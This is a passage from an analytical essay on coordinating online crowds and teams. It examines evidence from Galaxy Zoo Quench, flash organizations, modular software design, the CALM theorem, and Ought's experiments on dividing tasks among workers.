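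Crowston and colleagues conclude that the volunteers knew how to run an analysis but not which analyses a journal would want. In coordination theory, this is a usability dependency between the analysis and the writing. Professional astronomers manage it with knowledge they rarely spell out, and even advanced graduate students can struggle with it. Without that knowledge, the volunteers also couldn't divide the analysis into smaller jobs for each other.

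### The easy part failed first

Crowston and colleagues had expected the trouble to come later, in the writing, because the separate analyses looked much easier to coordinate. The sections of a paper are tightly coupled, since the results have to answer the introduction's question. Another group of researchers had built a system that divides paper writing into microtasks, and still observed "considerable interaction among group members".

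Quench stalled in the pooled analysis, although a simple reading of Thompson also implies that a crowd without a manager should cope with that part and fail at the reciprocal writing.

This criticism applies less to Thompson, because he limited his rules for pooled work to stable, repetitive situations. Classifying galaxies fits that description, and the scientists had written good rules for it. Nobody had written rules for finding an interesting trend, and the volunteers didn't know enough to write their own. The flow of work indicates how much people need to communicate, but not whether anyone can tell them what counts as a good result.

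The analyses may also have been more interdependent than they looked, because they drew on the same data and had to support one article. If one volunteer leaves out galaxies that another keeps, their findings may not belong in the same paper. The long dispute over the sample therefore arose partly from this interdependence. The writing never began, so it can't have caused the failure, and the forecast that it would be difficult remains untested.

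The leader had supplied both astronomical judgment and the authority to decide, so the fact that the project stopped while the leader was away doesn't prove that it needed a manager. A volunteer with authority but no knowledge of astrophysics could have ended the argument about the sample, though perhaps by picking a bad one. The volunteers might also have agreed among themselves if an astronomer with no authority had told them which results were worth pursuing. The project's other scientists presumably had that judgment, but it was missing from the discussion.

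Mechanical Novel, a story-writing system, was also open-ended. According to Kim and Robert, workers in each round chose goals for improving a story, and other workers then revised it to meet them. No requester set those goals, and the workers came up with better ideas as they went along. An unclear goal seems to do less harm when workers can recognize a good result. Anyone who reads stories can tell whether an ending is dull, but few people know enough to judge whether a comparison of galaxies would interest a journal.

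### Plans that nobody could change

While Quench had too little planning, the web development teams in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Retelny, Bernstein and Melissa Valentine, had too much. The paper investigates whether workflows have failed at complex goals because their designers lacked imagination or because workflows have a more basic limit. The researchers followed 22 workers in six teams, each with a workflow and a website to develop, and examined the teams' chats, survey answers, activity records and finished work.

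The workflows helped the teams coordinate by showing people what to do and what would come next. But in many cases they also kept the teams from changing the plan when it needed to change. Suppose a programmer discovers that the approved design won't work on a phone. The designer has finished, the next step depends on the approved design, and the programmer's own step is to build it. Everyone can complete their assignment correctly and still produce a site that doesn't work for the half of its visitors who use phones.

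So the workflows coped with handoffs, a kind of coupling that planners can foresee, but failed at what Galbraith called exceptions. Retelny and colleagues suggest that workflows may never be enough for complex work, because it always requires people to adapt. Kim and Robert draw a similar lesson for crowd research in general. Eight of the ten studies they reviewed relied on plans and rules, which Kim and Robert think suit work poorly when its requirements emerge along the way. Their evidence comes mainly from the same six teams.

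Six case studies can't prove something impossible, and the researchers were also developing the flash organization as an alternative to workflows. Their conclusion is strongest for workflows that stay fixed once work begins. Turkomatic's plan could change during the work, and results improved when requesters changed it.

### Low pay, novices and poor software

All of these difficulties could have more ordinary causes, such as low pay. When CrowdForge's developers collected descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks on Mechanical Turk in February 2010, the most common payment was three cents.

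The evidence for this is mixed. In the CrowdForge study, a crowd also compiled a table comparing cars for a suburban family, which took 54 microtasks and cost $3.70. Nobody would make such a table alone, even when offered more than the whole crowd had earned. That offer was still tiny, though, and a professional researcher would probably have made the table for a professional's fee. In Lee and Makridis's model, better pay could raise the limit by persuading people to stay longer. But pay is a poor explanation for Quench, because its volunteers expected none and remained interested after the project had stalled.

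Inexperience explains more, but it comes in two kinds. Some novices lack skill and need easier tasks or training. CrowdForge's workers could not have planned a science story, yet some wrote good openings after journalists helped plan it. Other novices lack judgment and need someone to give them a standard, which for some work nobody can write down. Quench's volunteers could run analyses but had nobody to tell them which to choose. Neither kind explains the web development teams very well, since building websites takes people who can already design or program.

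Poor software and instructions caused some of the problems. Better handling of long numbers would have prevented several faulty files in Quench, and better instructions fixed CrowdForge's news openings. Volunteers surveyed by Crowston and colleagues after Quench complained about the tools, the data, unclear guidance, lack of time and lack of confidence. Only 183 of the 1,697 people on the mailing list responded, and 74 completed the survey, so it can't show which complaint mattered most. But the volunteers also needed to know which galaxies belonged in the sample, and better software would not have solved that problem.

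### Which account each project favors

| Project | Account it favors | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge's city articles | Coupling, since strangers did well when there was little of it | The goal was also clear, and there were only five articles |
| CrowdForge's science story | Missing expertise, which the journalists partly supplied | Better instructions helped too |
| Turkomatic | Unclear goals, since quality rose when the person who knew the goal stepped in | That person also saw the whole plan |
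| Galaxy Zoo Quench | Missing expertise of one kind, the judgment to recognize a useful result, which left the goal unclear | The volunteers also had to agree on one data set |
| The web development teams | Unclear goals, since the plan had to change during the work | The study had no comparison group |

Coupling is the least convincing complete explanation. It helps explain why CrowdForge's articles went well, but it doesn't fully explain any of the failures. Quench's writing phase would have been its clearest test.

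Crowston and colleagues recommend that similar projects give volunteers quick feedback on their proposals, though they doubt that feedback alone would always lead to a publishable result. A future project could test this with two groups of volunteers. In the first, an astronomer would only tell volunteers whether a journal would be interested in a given analysis. In the second, the astronomer could also choose the sample and assign the work. If both groups finished their papers, that would suggest the Quench volunteers had lacked only an adviser, whereas if only the second group did, it would suggest they had lacked a manager.

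## Whether roles and hierarchy solved the problem

Galaxy Zoo Quench lacked expert judgment about results and, for a time, anyone with the authority to decide. The Stanford researchers who developed flash teams and flash organizations added both to online work. In 2014 they replaced novices with experts who followed a plan, and in 2017 they put leaders above the experts and let the plan change.

### Experts who followed a plan

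A flash team's workflow consists of blocks, each with an input, instructions and an output. In the team that Retelny and colleagues tested most closely, a designer turned a rough sketch of an app into a mockup, a researcher listed its usability problems, and the designer fixed them. A developer then built a working version, the researcher tried it on users, and the developer revised it. Each block had a "directly responsible individual" who managed only that block.

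The experiment compared three flash teams with three self-managed teams, which had the same software, the same chat and similar experts but had to plan the job themselves. All six built an acceptable party-planning app. The flash teams took 13 hours and 2 minutes of work on average, and the self-managed teams took 23 hours and 47 minutes. Members of the self-managed teams often invented work while they waited for a colleague. They also did tasks in the wrong order, for example running the final user test on a mockup and never testing the software.

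Retelny and colleagues found that the flash teams used fewer hours of paid work, with a *p*-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with two groups of three teams. There are 20 ways to split six teams into two such groups, and only one puts the three teams with the fewest paid hours in the flash team group. In elapsed time, however, a self-managed team was the fastest, finishing in 12 hours and 24 minutes, while the flash teams took between 17 and 24 hours. That team also cost the most, $613. It was probably the one whose experts used the software as a shared "war room" and did everything together. If so, mutual adjustment got the work done sooner but cost more in wages.

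The experiment is good evidence for having an architect. It can't show whether a manager would have helped, because neither group had one for the whole project. Retelny and colleagues called for a comparison with teams led by project managers.

### A plan that people could change

Valentine and colleagues report that when the researchers piloted their next study with flash teams, the teams "kept failing" at complex, open-ended goals because nobody could fully break these down in advance. The workflow for turning a sketch into an app had worked because most apps need a mockup, a test and a revision in roughly that order. Someone inventing a card game may not know what to do next until they have seen some cards. Valentine and colleagues give no figures for the pilots, but their explanation fits what happened to the web development teams with fixed workflows.

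In a flash organization, many teams have a lead, and the organization's leader can decide everything or delegate decisions to the leads. When a worker finishes a task, the person one level up accepts it or sends it back with comments. As on a film crew, workers can coordinate by role without knowing each other, so a programmer who has just joined can tell from the structure who is designing the screens.

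Workers also send proposals for a new task, role or team one level up for a decision, and everyone can see and discuss them in a shared chat channel. Valentine and colleagues decided against letting everybody edit the structure directly, as in a wiki, because people who disagreed might keep undoing each other's changes. If only the leader could edit it, good ideas from lower down might go unheard. In Galbraith's terms, workers now had a way to send exceptions up the hierarchy, which microtask workers lacked, and a team lead could settle many of them before they reached the leader.

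Flash teams were somewhat more flexible than this contrast suggests. A requester could pause a team, change its structure and resume work, or approve a request for another developer. In a team making an animated film, the director fired the illustrator after a heated argument about artistic direction. Flash organizations made such changes routine and let every worker propose them.

### An ambulance app, a card game and a workshop portal

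Valentine and colleagues recruited leaders from outside their group for three projects and gave each project a budget, the software and six weeks. A medical student wanted a tablet app that ambulance crews could use to report a patient's injuries on the way to the hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and a member of a technology lab at the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for running client workshops.

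| Project | Spending | Median time for software to hire someone | Changes to the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 13 min 40 s | 335 |
| Card game | $6,650 | 12 min 30 s | 113 |
| Workshop portal | $36,604 | 15 min 13 s | 118 |

The 24 teams had 93 workers, including 22 team leads, and completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. Spending averaged about $27 per hour of work. The software hired 75 workers by offering jobs, first-come, first-served, to experts who had already passed a test. When leaders chose people themselves, the median hire took 15 hours.

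All three projects finished within the six weeks. Three outside experts assessed each product and found that it met its goal and was at least average for products of similar scope. That is a modest standard, and the workshop portal met a reduced goal. Its leader feared the project would miss its deadline and exceed its budget, so the teams revised their plans to produce something less ambitious. A changeable plan has the advantage of allowing such revisions, but they also make success easier to achieve.

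The ambulance app changed most after the medical student showed an early version to local users, whose feedback made it clear that the app needed a redesign to handle severely injured patients. The student, who knew what the app had to do, sketched new screens. The team leads then used their knowledge of the work required to turn the sketches into 15 new tasks for designers, programmers and testers. A flash team's workflow could also have included a user test and a revision, but nobody could have known how much work the revision would take, or which skills it would need, before hearing the users' objections.

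For the card game, the leaders hired twelve poets to write a short poem for each card. This looked like pooled work, since no poet needed to see another's poems. When the leaders reviewed the poems, they realized they wanted a consistent tone and hired another poet, the "Chief Poetry Officer", to turn the poems into a unified set. Thompson's remedy for pooled work is a standard, but to set one, someone would have had to describe the tone before there were any poems to judge.

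The additional poet did a final edit, whereas Lawrence and Lorsch's integrators reconciled different trades. An architect who foresaw the problem could have included that edit in a fixed workflow. The leaders acted as managers when they read all the poems, saw that the poems didn't match, and used their authority to create a new job.

### Who made the 566 changes

Valentine and colleagues write that leaders made 9.4% of the 566 changes to the three structures, team leads 68.2% and other members 22.4%. But they also give percentages for each project, and these lead to a different result. For example, the ambulance project's leader made 7.2% of its 335 changes, which is 24, and its team leads made 92.8%, which is 311. The same calculation for all three projects gives these numbers:

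| Project | Leaders | Team leads | Other members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | 24 | 311 | 0 | 335 |
| Card game | 24 | 54 | 35 | 113 |
| Workshop portal | 79 | 21 | 18 | 118 |
| All three | 127 (22.4%) | 386 (68.2%) | 53 (9.4%) | 566 |

The table's share for team leads matches the text, but the other two shares are swapped. Either the sentence or the column headings must be wrong, and the descriptions of the projects don't settle which. The workshop portal's leader often reorganized the teams himself, which fits 79 changes better than 18. But a marketing worker on the ambulance project submitted four changes to replace a web page, and the table lists none for that project's ordinary members, though he may have counted as a team lead. Ordinary members may therefore have submitted more than a fifth of all changes or less than a tenth, which makes it hard to judge how far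 the system let them contribute ideas.

The 68.2% for team leads is the same either way, but it comes mostly from the ambulance app, which accounts for 311 of their 386 changes. In the other two projects combined, team leads made 75 of 231 changes, or 32%. The figures record who submitted a change, not who thought of it. After the ambulance app's user tests, the team leads submitted the new tasks, but the redesign followed the leader's sketches. The figures also count a request for more time on one task the same as a request for a new team.

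For small bug fixes, workers saw little need to keep the task list up to date. They talked to each other directly as they found, claimed and fixed bugs. Proposing a ten-minute repair and waiting for a review could take longer than the repair. So people inside a hierarchy went back to mutual adjustment when the work was small and urgent. Other workers wanted more of an architect, and wished the leaders had planned more thoroughly and made fewer changes.

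### Success without a comparison group

Valentine and colleagues claimed only that flash organizations can achieve complex, open-ended goals. They chose a field study to show that this was possible and to see how it happened, and they acknowledged that a randomized experiment would better isolate causes. Their three successes therefore show that online crowds can do such work, but not that the crowds needed managers.

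The failed pilots are the closest thing to a comparison group. Flash teams also consist of paid experts, so the pilots are evidence against the idea that skill and pay alone made the difference. But the hierarchy, the freedom to change the plan and the hiring throughout the project were introduced together, so a team of equals who could change their own plan might have done just as well.

Comparisons with microtask crowds are weaker still, because the workers differed in many ways. Flash organization workers had to complete a trial task of one to three hours to qualify. They earned their usual hourly rates, mostly between $15 and $30, and could talk by text and video. Pay matters even when researchers assign people at random. Lakhani, Riedl and Woolley put 260 people into 52 online teams, offered varying cash rewards for solving a complex innovation problem in ten days, and found that cash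 was one driver of effort.

The workers may also have relied on their roles less than the design assumed. Leaders tended to rehire people they had worked with instead of finding strangers for each new task. Stanford HAI's *Flash Teams* (2025), an interview with Valentine and Bernstein about their book of the same name, quotes Bernstein saying that roles turned over quickly while the people in them often stayed. By the fifth week, a programmer and a designer might have coordinated well because they knew each other. In the same interview, Valentine compares such a project to building a house, where the client has to rely on an experienced general contractor, which is sensible advice, but the three projects didn't test it.

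A fair test would give every team the same goal, pay, chat, software and pool of experts, and the same surprise halfway through, such as users rejecting the prototype. Some teams would have to keep to the original plan, some could change it without approval, and some would need a leader to review each change. If the teams that changed their plans freely did better than those with a fixed plan, that would show the value of adapting. Only a further improvement in the teams with a leader would show the value of a manager. All the teams would need the same information about what the client wanted, or the leader's advantage might come only from having spoken to the client. The judges shouldn't know which kind of team made each product.

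Cost is one obstacle. The three flash organizations spent an average of about $29,800, so ten teams of each kind, thirty in all, would cost nearly $900,000. The six teams that built party-planning apps cost an average of $360 each, and thirty such teams would cost about $11,000. But their projects took about a day, which leaves little time for a plan to go wrong.

### Later experiments with leaders and teams

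Later experiments have tested parts of this comparison. *Self-Organizing Teams in Online Work Settings* (Lykourentzou and Vinella, 2021) found that online workers who formed their own teams produced better results than workers who had no say in whom they worked with. This supports letting workers choose their teammates, but it doesn't show how they would perform with or without a manager once the work begins.

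Zhou, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) did include managers in *In Search of the Dream Team*. They randomly assigned 135 Mechanical Turk workers to teams of three, which played ten rounds of a word-guessing game. In some teams, one member became the manager and could choose from a list of ways to work, such as voting on answers or giving each other critical feedback. These teams averaged 4.5 points a round, while teams without any instructions averaged 4.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the managers chose how their teams worked but did not divide the work, and most were reluctant to experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about leaders like the medical student, who could hire people and redesign the product.

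The best teams in that experiment, with 6.6 points, took instructions from software that tried different options and favored those that had led to high scores. It eventually recommended an elected leader to two of nine teams, majority voting to four, and no particular hierarchy to three. A leader may therefore help some teams and not others, even when they do identical work. But the software had only ten rounds to try 405 combinations, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

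A larger experiment found a clear benefit from leaders. In *The Value of Leadership*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2021) studied 281 teams of customers at an escape room in Munich, where a team has an hour to solve a series of puzzles. On randomly chosen days, staff encouraged teams to pick a leader before they started. Of these teams, 63% finished in time, compared with 44% of the others. Members of the encouraged teams tended to spend less time standing together and more time searching for information separately, which suggests that leaders helped divide the work.

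The leaders started with no more information than their teammates, so the benefit can't have come from a wider initial view of the task. It may not have come only from coordination either, because the encouragement worked about equally well whether staff told teams that the leader should coordinate them or motivate them. The teams also spent only an hour together in one room, whereas flash organizations bring together strangers who work remotely for weeks.

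By contrast, the designers of one system for online investigations removed its team leaders. *OSINT Research Studios* (2024) describes the system, in which crowds help an expert gather information from public sources. At first, each team had a leader who divided the tasks and communicated with the expert. The teams said they didn't find the role useful, so the designers instead gave them five minutes at the start of each session to discuss strategy. The expert could still give feedback and move whole teams from one task to another.

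## Whether the task or the way it is divided creates the need

Researchers gave leaders to escape-room teams without changing the task. One could instead keep the people the same and divide the work differently. If a better division removes the dependencies between workers, then the old division created the need for a manager, but if no division removes them, the task did.

Software designers call the goal of such a division modularity, which means building something from parts that people can work on and change separately.

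### Thick walls and thin partitions

Herbert Simon, whose theory of cognitive limits was Galbraith's starting point, called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. His example was a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that split each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, while the whole building takes days. The rooms barely affect each other over a few hours, and over a few days they do so only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slower change.

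Simon thought organizations often work like this, because people deal mostly with their own department. In the city guide, the harbor writers could ignore the old-town walk for days and then need only one fact about it, such as its length in pages. An editor who collected a few such facts could fit the parts together without reading them all.

### One program, two divisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) uses a small program to show that the number of facts the parts must exchange depends on where the divisions fall. The program takes a list of lines, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. "Old Town Walk" would also appear as "Town Walk Old" and "Walk Old Town".

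Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each step a separate part: reading the lines, shifting the words, alphabetizing and printing. He proposed instead hiding a design decision inside each part. One part stores the lines, and the others can access the text only through calls that return, say, the third character of the second word in line five. The programmers who write the other parts never learn how the lines are stored.

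He then listed five decisions that might change and worked out which parts somebody would have to rewrite.

| Change | Flowchart division | Parnas's division |
|---|---|---|
| The input has a new format | 1 part | 1 part |
| The lines no longer all fit in memory | Every part | 1 part |
| The program packs characters differently | Every part | 1 part |
| The program stores shifted lines in full, not as an index | 3 parts | 1 part |
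| The program alphabetizes gradually, not all at once | 2 parts | 1 part |

Both divisions could produce identical running programs, differing only in how the work is assigned. With the flowchart division, the groups must design shared tables together before they can work separately. With Parnas's division, they agree on some function names and what information each function takes, and can start much sooner. In this case the division creates most of the need to coordinate.

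Parnas advised designers to begin by listing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to confine each one to a single part of the program. This requires an architect who can guess what will change. Parnas admitted that he had made a mistake by fixing the order of the shifted lines, which needlessly ruled out some designs. His evidence was also limited, because the program was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. Students had used his division successfully in a class project, but he reported no timed comparison of the two divisions.

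### A matrix for two walks

Engineers record dependencies in a design structure matrix, which lists the same jobs down the side and across the top. A mark means the row's job depends on the column's job. The matrix below covers the old-town walk and the hill walk.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old-town research | – | × | | | | |
| 2. Old-town route | × | – | × | | × | |
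| 3. Old-town map | | × | – | | | |
| 4. Hill research | | | | – | × | |
| 5. Hill route | | × | | × | – | × |
| 6. Hill map | | | × | | × | – |

Each researcher checks the stops on a route, and each route depends on what the research finds and what the map can show. The two routes have to meet, and the hill map copies its symbols from the old-town map.

If the publisher puts the researchers, route writers and mapmakers in separate teams, eight of the eleven marks cross team boundaries. If it forms one team for each walk, only three do. An architect can remove those three by deciding in advance where the walks meet and which symbols the maps use. As long as those decisions hold, both teams depend on them but not on each other.

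In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues represented Parnas's program in such matrices and valued the designs with a method based on financial options. Their results were consistent with his conclusions.

Counting marks treats every dependency as equally important and every change as equally likely. If the publisher keeps changing the map symbols, organizing teams by trade is better, because only the mapmakers have to redo their work. The best division therefore depends on which unexpected changes occur.

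A good division can also be hard to find. In the early 1960s the architect Christopher Alexander tried to find one by computer. He listed 141 requirements for a village in India, such as protecting young trees from goats, and about 1,400 interactions between them. His program looked for groups of requirements with few links to other groups. Gabriel's *Notes For "Notes On 'Notes'"* describes an attempt to reproduce the results. Alexander had noticed that the most natural groups often overlap, so dividing the requirements into separate groups has to split some of the natural ones.

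Alexander's program also worked from the top down, splitting the village in two and then splitting each half. Gabriel compared the three pairs of halves that could have led to the four published groups. The pair that apparently produced them scored worst, at −434, while the best pair scored −645 (lower is better). Gabriel concluded that the best first split doesn't necessarily lead to the best final groups. This is a problem for any method that divides work from the top down, including factored cognition.

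MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak used matrices to compare software from different kinds of organization, and found evidence that a product's design is related to the design of the organization behind it. Some marks in a matrix of finished work may therefore exist because of who worked together rather than because the task required them.

### When more news can do no harm

Parnas compared two ways of dividing one program. Computer scientists have since proved a theorem about which problems need coordination no matter how cleverly they are programmed. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain it in *Keeping CALM* for groups of computers whose messages can arrive late and out of order. Coordination slows these groups because the computers have to wait for each other. They report that some advanced storage systems can spend 90% of their time waiting, and that a system that avoided coordination ran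 more than a hundred times faster.

As with the joint list of bakeries, extra input to a monotone program *P* never removes anything from its output. For any sets of input *S* and *T*,

if *S* ⊆ *T*, then *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

According to the CALM theorem, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotone.

Suppose the twelve writers send each other lists of the places they cover. Anyone who sees the same café on two lists can report the duplicate immediately, because no later list will make the report wrong. But nobody can safely report that the fish market is missing until all twelve lists have arrived. To tell when they have all arrived, a writer must know that there are twelve writers, which strangers in a microtask crowd usually wouldn't.

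Hellerstein and Alvaro distinguish coordination that a problem requires from coordination that only a particular solution requires. Drivers may need traffic lights where two roads cross, but not if an overpass carries one road over the other. Their software example is Amazon's shopping cart, which several computers track at once. Deleting an item isn't monotone, because the cart shrinks. But if the computers record deletions in a second list that only grows, the order in which additions and deletions arrive doesn't matter.

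Checkout still needed coordination, since a late request could get lost. A later design removed that need by having the customer's browser send a list of all its earlier requests with the checkout, so that each computer can wait for any that have not arrived. Similarly, the guide's writers could end their last message with the number of entries they have sent.

### From computers to organizations

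In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Harang Ju of Johns Hopkins University applies the theorem to human work. Ju defines a history as everything that has happened so far. A task is monotone if, whenever a history grows, every outcome that was acceptable before either remains acceptable or can be extended to one that is.

Ju's "bridge theorem" connects this definition to Thompson's types. Pooled work is monotone and needs no coordination to be correct. Sequential work is monotone if results arrive in the right order. Reciprocal work may or may not be monotone, depending on the feedback. Feedback is additive when people can keep what they have done, as when a reviewer adds a note about parking to a finished walk. It is retractive when they must withdraw something, as when the reviewer rejects the starting point. Even a correction can be additive, because changing "at least five cafés open late"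 to "at least six" leaves the first statement true.

The part about retractive feedback holds by definition, as Ju acknowledges, and the other parts nearly do. Ju's definition of pooled work requires that each piece be monotone and that the pieces always combine into a valid whole, and the definition of sequential work allows only steps that retract nothing. The theorem is therefore mainly a translation of Thompson's terms into more precise ones and isn't independent evidence about organizations.

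Ju's definition of monotone may also be too weak for some tasks. It matches what Hellerstein (2026) calls Relational Monotonicity in *Complete CALM*, a condition that is not enough when a task has several acceptable outcomes that can't be combined. Suppose the two walks may cross at either the east or the west steps, and both will stay open. No news about the city can rule out either crossing, but two writers who choose separately may choose different ones. Ju's definition catches this problem only if each writer's choice counts as news that limits the other's options. Ju's practical checklist does catch it, because it includes checking whether the correctness of one piece depends on the content of another.

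The bridge theorem also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents break this assumption because their answers vary from run to run. Their messages can also drift in meaning as they pass between agents, even if no step contains an obvious error. So a handoff that is safe in theory may still need someone to check it.

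### How much coordination is avoidable

Suppose a firm has *n* tasks. Each costs 1 without coordination and *c* with it, and a share *f* of them need it. Coordinating every task costs *nc*. Coordinating only those that need it costs *n*(1 − *f*) + *nfc*. The difference is *n*(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1), so the share of spending that the firm could avoid is

(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1) / *c*.

If *f* is 0.26 and *c* is 2.3, this is 0.74 × 1.3 / 2.3, or about 42%. Ju's abstract calls this a share of coordination spending, but the formula divides by all spending, including the work itself. The avoidable share of coordination spending alone would be 1 − *f*, or 74%. Both figures are upper limits because they assume the firm coordinates every task, including those it could leave to simple rules.

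Ju took the value of *f* from 65 business workflows, each suitable for a team of two to five. Ju alone classified them, judging 48 (74%) to be monotone, including nine that needed only the right order, and 17 (26%) to be non-monotone. All four workflows in risk and compliance were monotone, because they consisted mainly of separate analyses, but only four of the seven in finance were. Ju reports having counted borderline cases as non-monotone, which is hard to reconcile with Ju's estimate that doing so would lower the monotone share to 60%.

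An AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, then applied Ju's checklist to 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations, and labeled 42% of them monotone, with shares ranging from 32% in management to 52% in the sciences. With these tasks, the avoidable share at the same *c* falls to 24%. The model's results had matched Ju's on at least 95% of the 65 workflows, which shows that it could apply the checklist but not that the checklist is right. Each O\*NET entry describes what one worker does, so the labels also depend on the model's assumptions about how several people would share the job.

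The value of *c* came from a simulation in which three AI models from 2025 did ten tasks, ten times each, with and without an orchestrator. The orchestrator planned the work, passed on results and reconciled conflicts. Without it, each agent saw only its own assignment and, if the work was sequential, the previous agent's output. A program then joined the agents' answers. Runs with an orchestrator used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

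Without the orchestrator, the four pooled tasks succeeded in at least 90% of runs with every model. The two sequential tasks succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs. The four non-monotone tasks failed in all 120 runs, and adding the orchestrator fixed most of those failures.

That result is less surprising given the design of the four tasks. Each task limited the combined requests, for example to $50 million for five divisions or 25 positions for five departments, and agents that can't see each other's requests can easily ask for too much. Capping each division's request at $10 million would have kept the total within the limit, but Ju compared the orchestrator only with no coordination.

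### Dividing the money first

Ju also reclassified ten of the workflows under a different but reasonable way of dividing the work, and three of them changed class. A product review became non-monotone when reviewers could reject earlier specifications. An investment budget became monotone when each division received a fixed amount in advance, and the assignment of repair technicians became monotone when each region had its own technicians. Of the five non-monotone workflows in the test, two stopped needing coordination once somebody had split up the shared resource.

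Somebody still has to decide on the split. In Hellerstein's terms, that decision is a commitment, a choice that permanently rules out some possibility, as closing the polls early rules out late ballots. Fixing the budgets in advance moves the commitment from the middle of the work to the beginning.

It may also change the task. If every chapter of the guide gets eight pages, the twelve writers can ignore each other's page counts, but they can no longer produce a guide with fourteen pages on the markets. The eight-page rule is a better division of the same task if the publisher wants any 96 pages that fit together. But if the publisher wants the pages to go wherever the best material turns up, the goal itself requires comparing chapters, and giving each one eight pages would meet it only by luck.

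### Seventeen shared resources

All 17 non-monotone workflows involved sharing something limited, such as money, staff, production capacity or stock. Ju classifies them as reciprocal, but Crowston and colleagues liken sharing a common resource to Thompson's pooled type. On their reading, every workflow in Ju's list that needs coordination would be pooled, although the bridge theorem implies that pooled work needs no coordination.

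Ju avoids the contradiction by definition, because pieces count as pooled only if they always combine into a valid whole, and pieces that might together exceed a limit don't. But "reciprocal" then no longer means that work goes back and forth. None of the 17 workflows or the simulated tasks is non-monotone only because people keep revising each other's work, as the two route writers do. The data therefore support the advice to watch shared limits, but they hardly test Thompson's view of reciprocal work.

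### A lock instead of a manager

Ju defines coordination as any mechanism that enforces an order or keeps workers in step. Programmers often use a lock, which lets only one program at a time change something. A lock on the guide's page count would protect the total without a supervisor, as would the shared ledger that rejects claims beyond page 96. Hellerstein describes another solution, which is to let only one participant make a given choice. That participant could be an editor or, for the crossing of the two walks, one of the route writers.

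Even a perfect test for non-monotone tasks would show only which tasks need some coordination mechanism, and a manager would have to do better than the one that takes the least effort. Ju's simulation can't show whether the orchestrator did, because it counted a budget as valid if it included all five divisions and stayed within $50 million, even if most of the money went to the division that needed it least. Ju also notes that monotone work can benefit from coordination for other reasons, since sections written separately may all be correct but still be repetitive or inconsistent in style.

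Sometimes it is easier to repair a conflict than to prevent it. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of an online store that sells an item it has run out of, then sends the customer an apology and a coupon. The guide's writers could likewise hand in 104 pages and have someone cut eight at the end. Cutting listings might take an afternoon, but cutting one stop from a walk could mean planning both routes again.

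## How far people and models get without context

Ju's simulated agents each had a well-defined business task. Factored cognition is meant for much harder problems, and experimenters have tried it, first with programmers and later with AI agents.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and start a program. A second player, who hadn't seen the first one work, then had ten minutes to continue from the notes and code, and so on. A relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

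The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. The organizers estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. At that rate, 48 hours of solo work would have solved 32 to 144 problems.

But nobody rigorously compared relays with people working alone. Fifteen of the 40 relays also stopped after five turns or fewer, at most 50 minutes of work. The average volunteer had fewer than three turns, so had little chance to improve. The organizers concluded only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. They couldn't tell whether the problems, the mix of players or the software was the cause.

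The players could read the original problem and all the earlier notes, but they had little time to. One player sometimes needed the whole turn to read a ten-page document. In Lee and Makridis's model of crowd work, if catching up on earlier work takes a fifth as long as doing it, people with ten minutes each can't get a project past 50 minutes' worth of work, however many take part. Some of the puzzles probably needed more than 50 minutes.

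The longest relay went through 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work. The players had to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. One line of the program failed to record a number's first digit as used. The mistake survived to the last player and probably contributed to the relay's failure, because ten minutes was too short to find it in a large, unfamiliar program. A simple test on ten-digit numbers might have exposed it. Only one qualifies, 9876543210, and its only 9 is the first digit, so a program with this bug would not have counted it. Anyone could have run that test without knowing what the earlier players had tried.

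Players helped their successors by using brackets and strikethrough to mark notes to skip. On one problem, several also helped by spending their turns tidying the document and writing down what to do next. One player made the most progress when an earlier player had briefly acted as an architect by writing down a clear next step. One such step, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, took ten minutes and required no understanding of the full problem.

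### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) later divided a task among workers who couldn't see all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert picked quotes to rebut them. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the argument failed.

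| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges could therefore detect some bad arguments, though they also rejected most of the good ones. Even this result depends on the rules for combining the judges' estimates, which Ought chose after seeing the data and separately for each row. Under another plausible rule, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones in the longer arguments, so they were wrong about 21 of the 49 instead of 15. The rule mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

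The experiment also doesn't show that dividing an argument further helps, because the results in the last two rows are too close and some judges in the last row saw more text. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and the same person wrote each claim and the argument for it.

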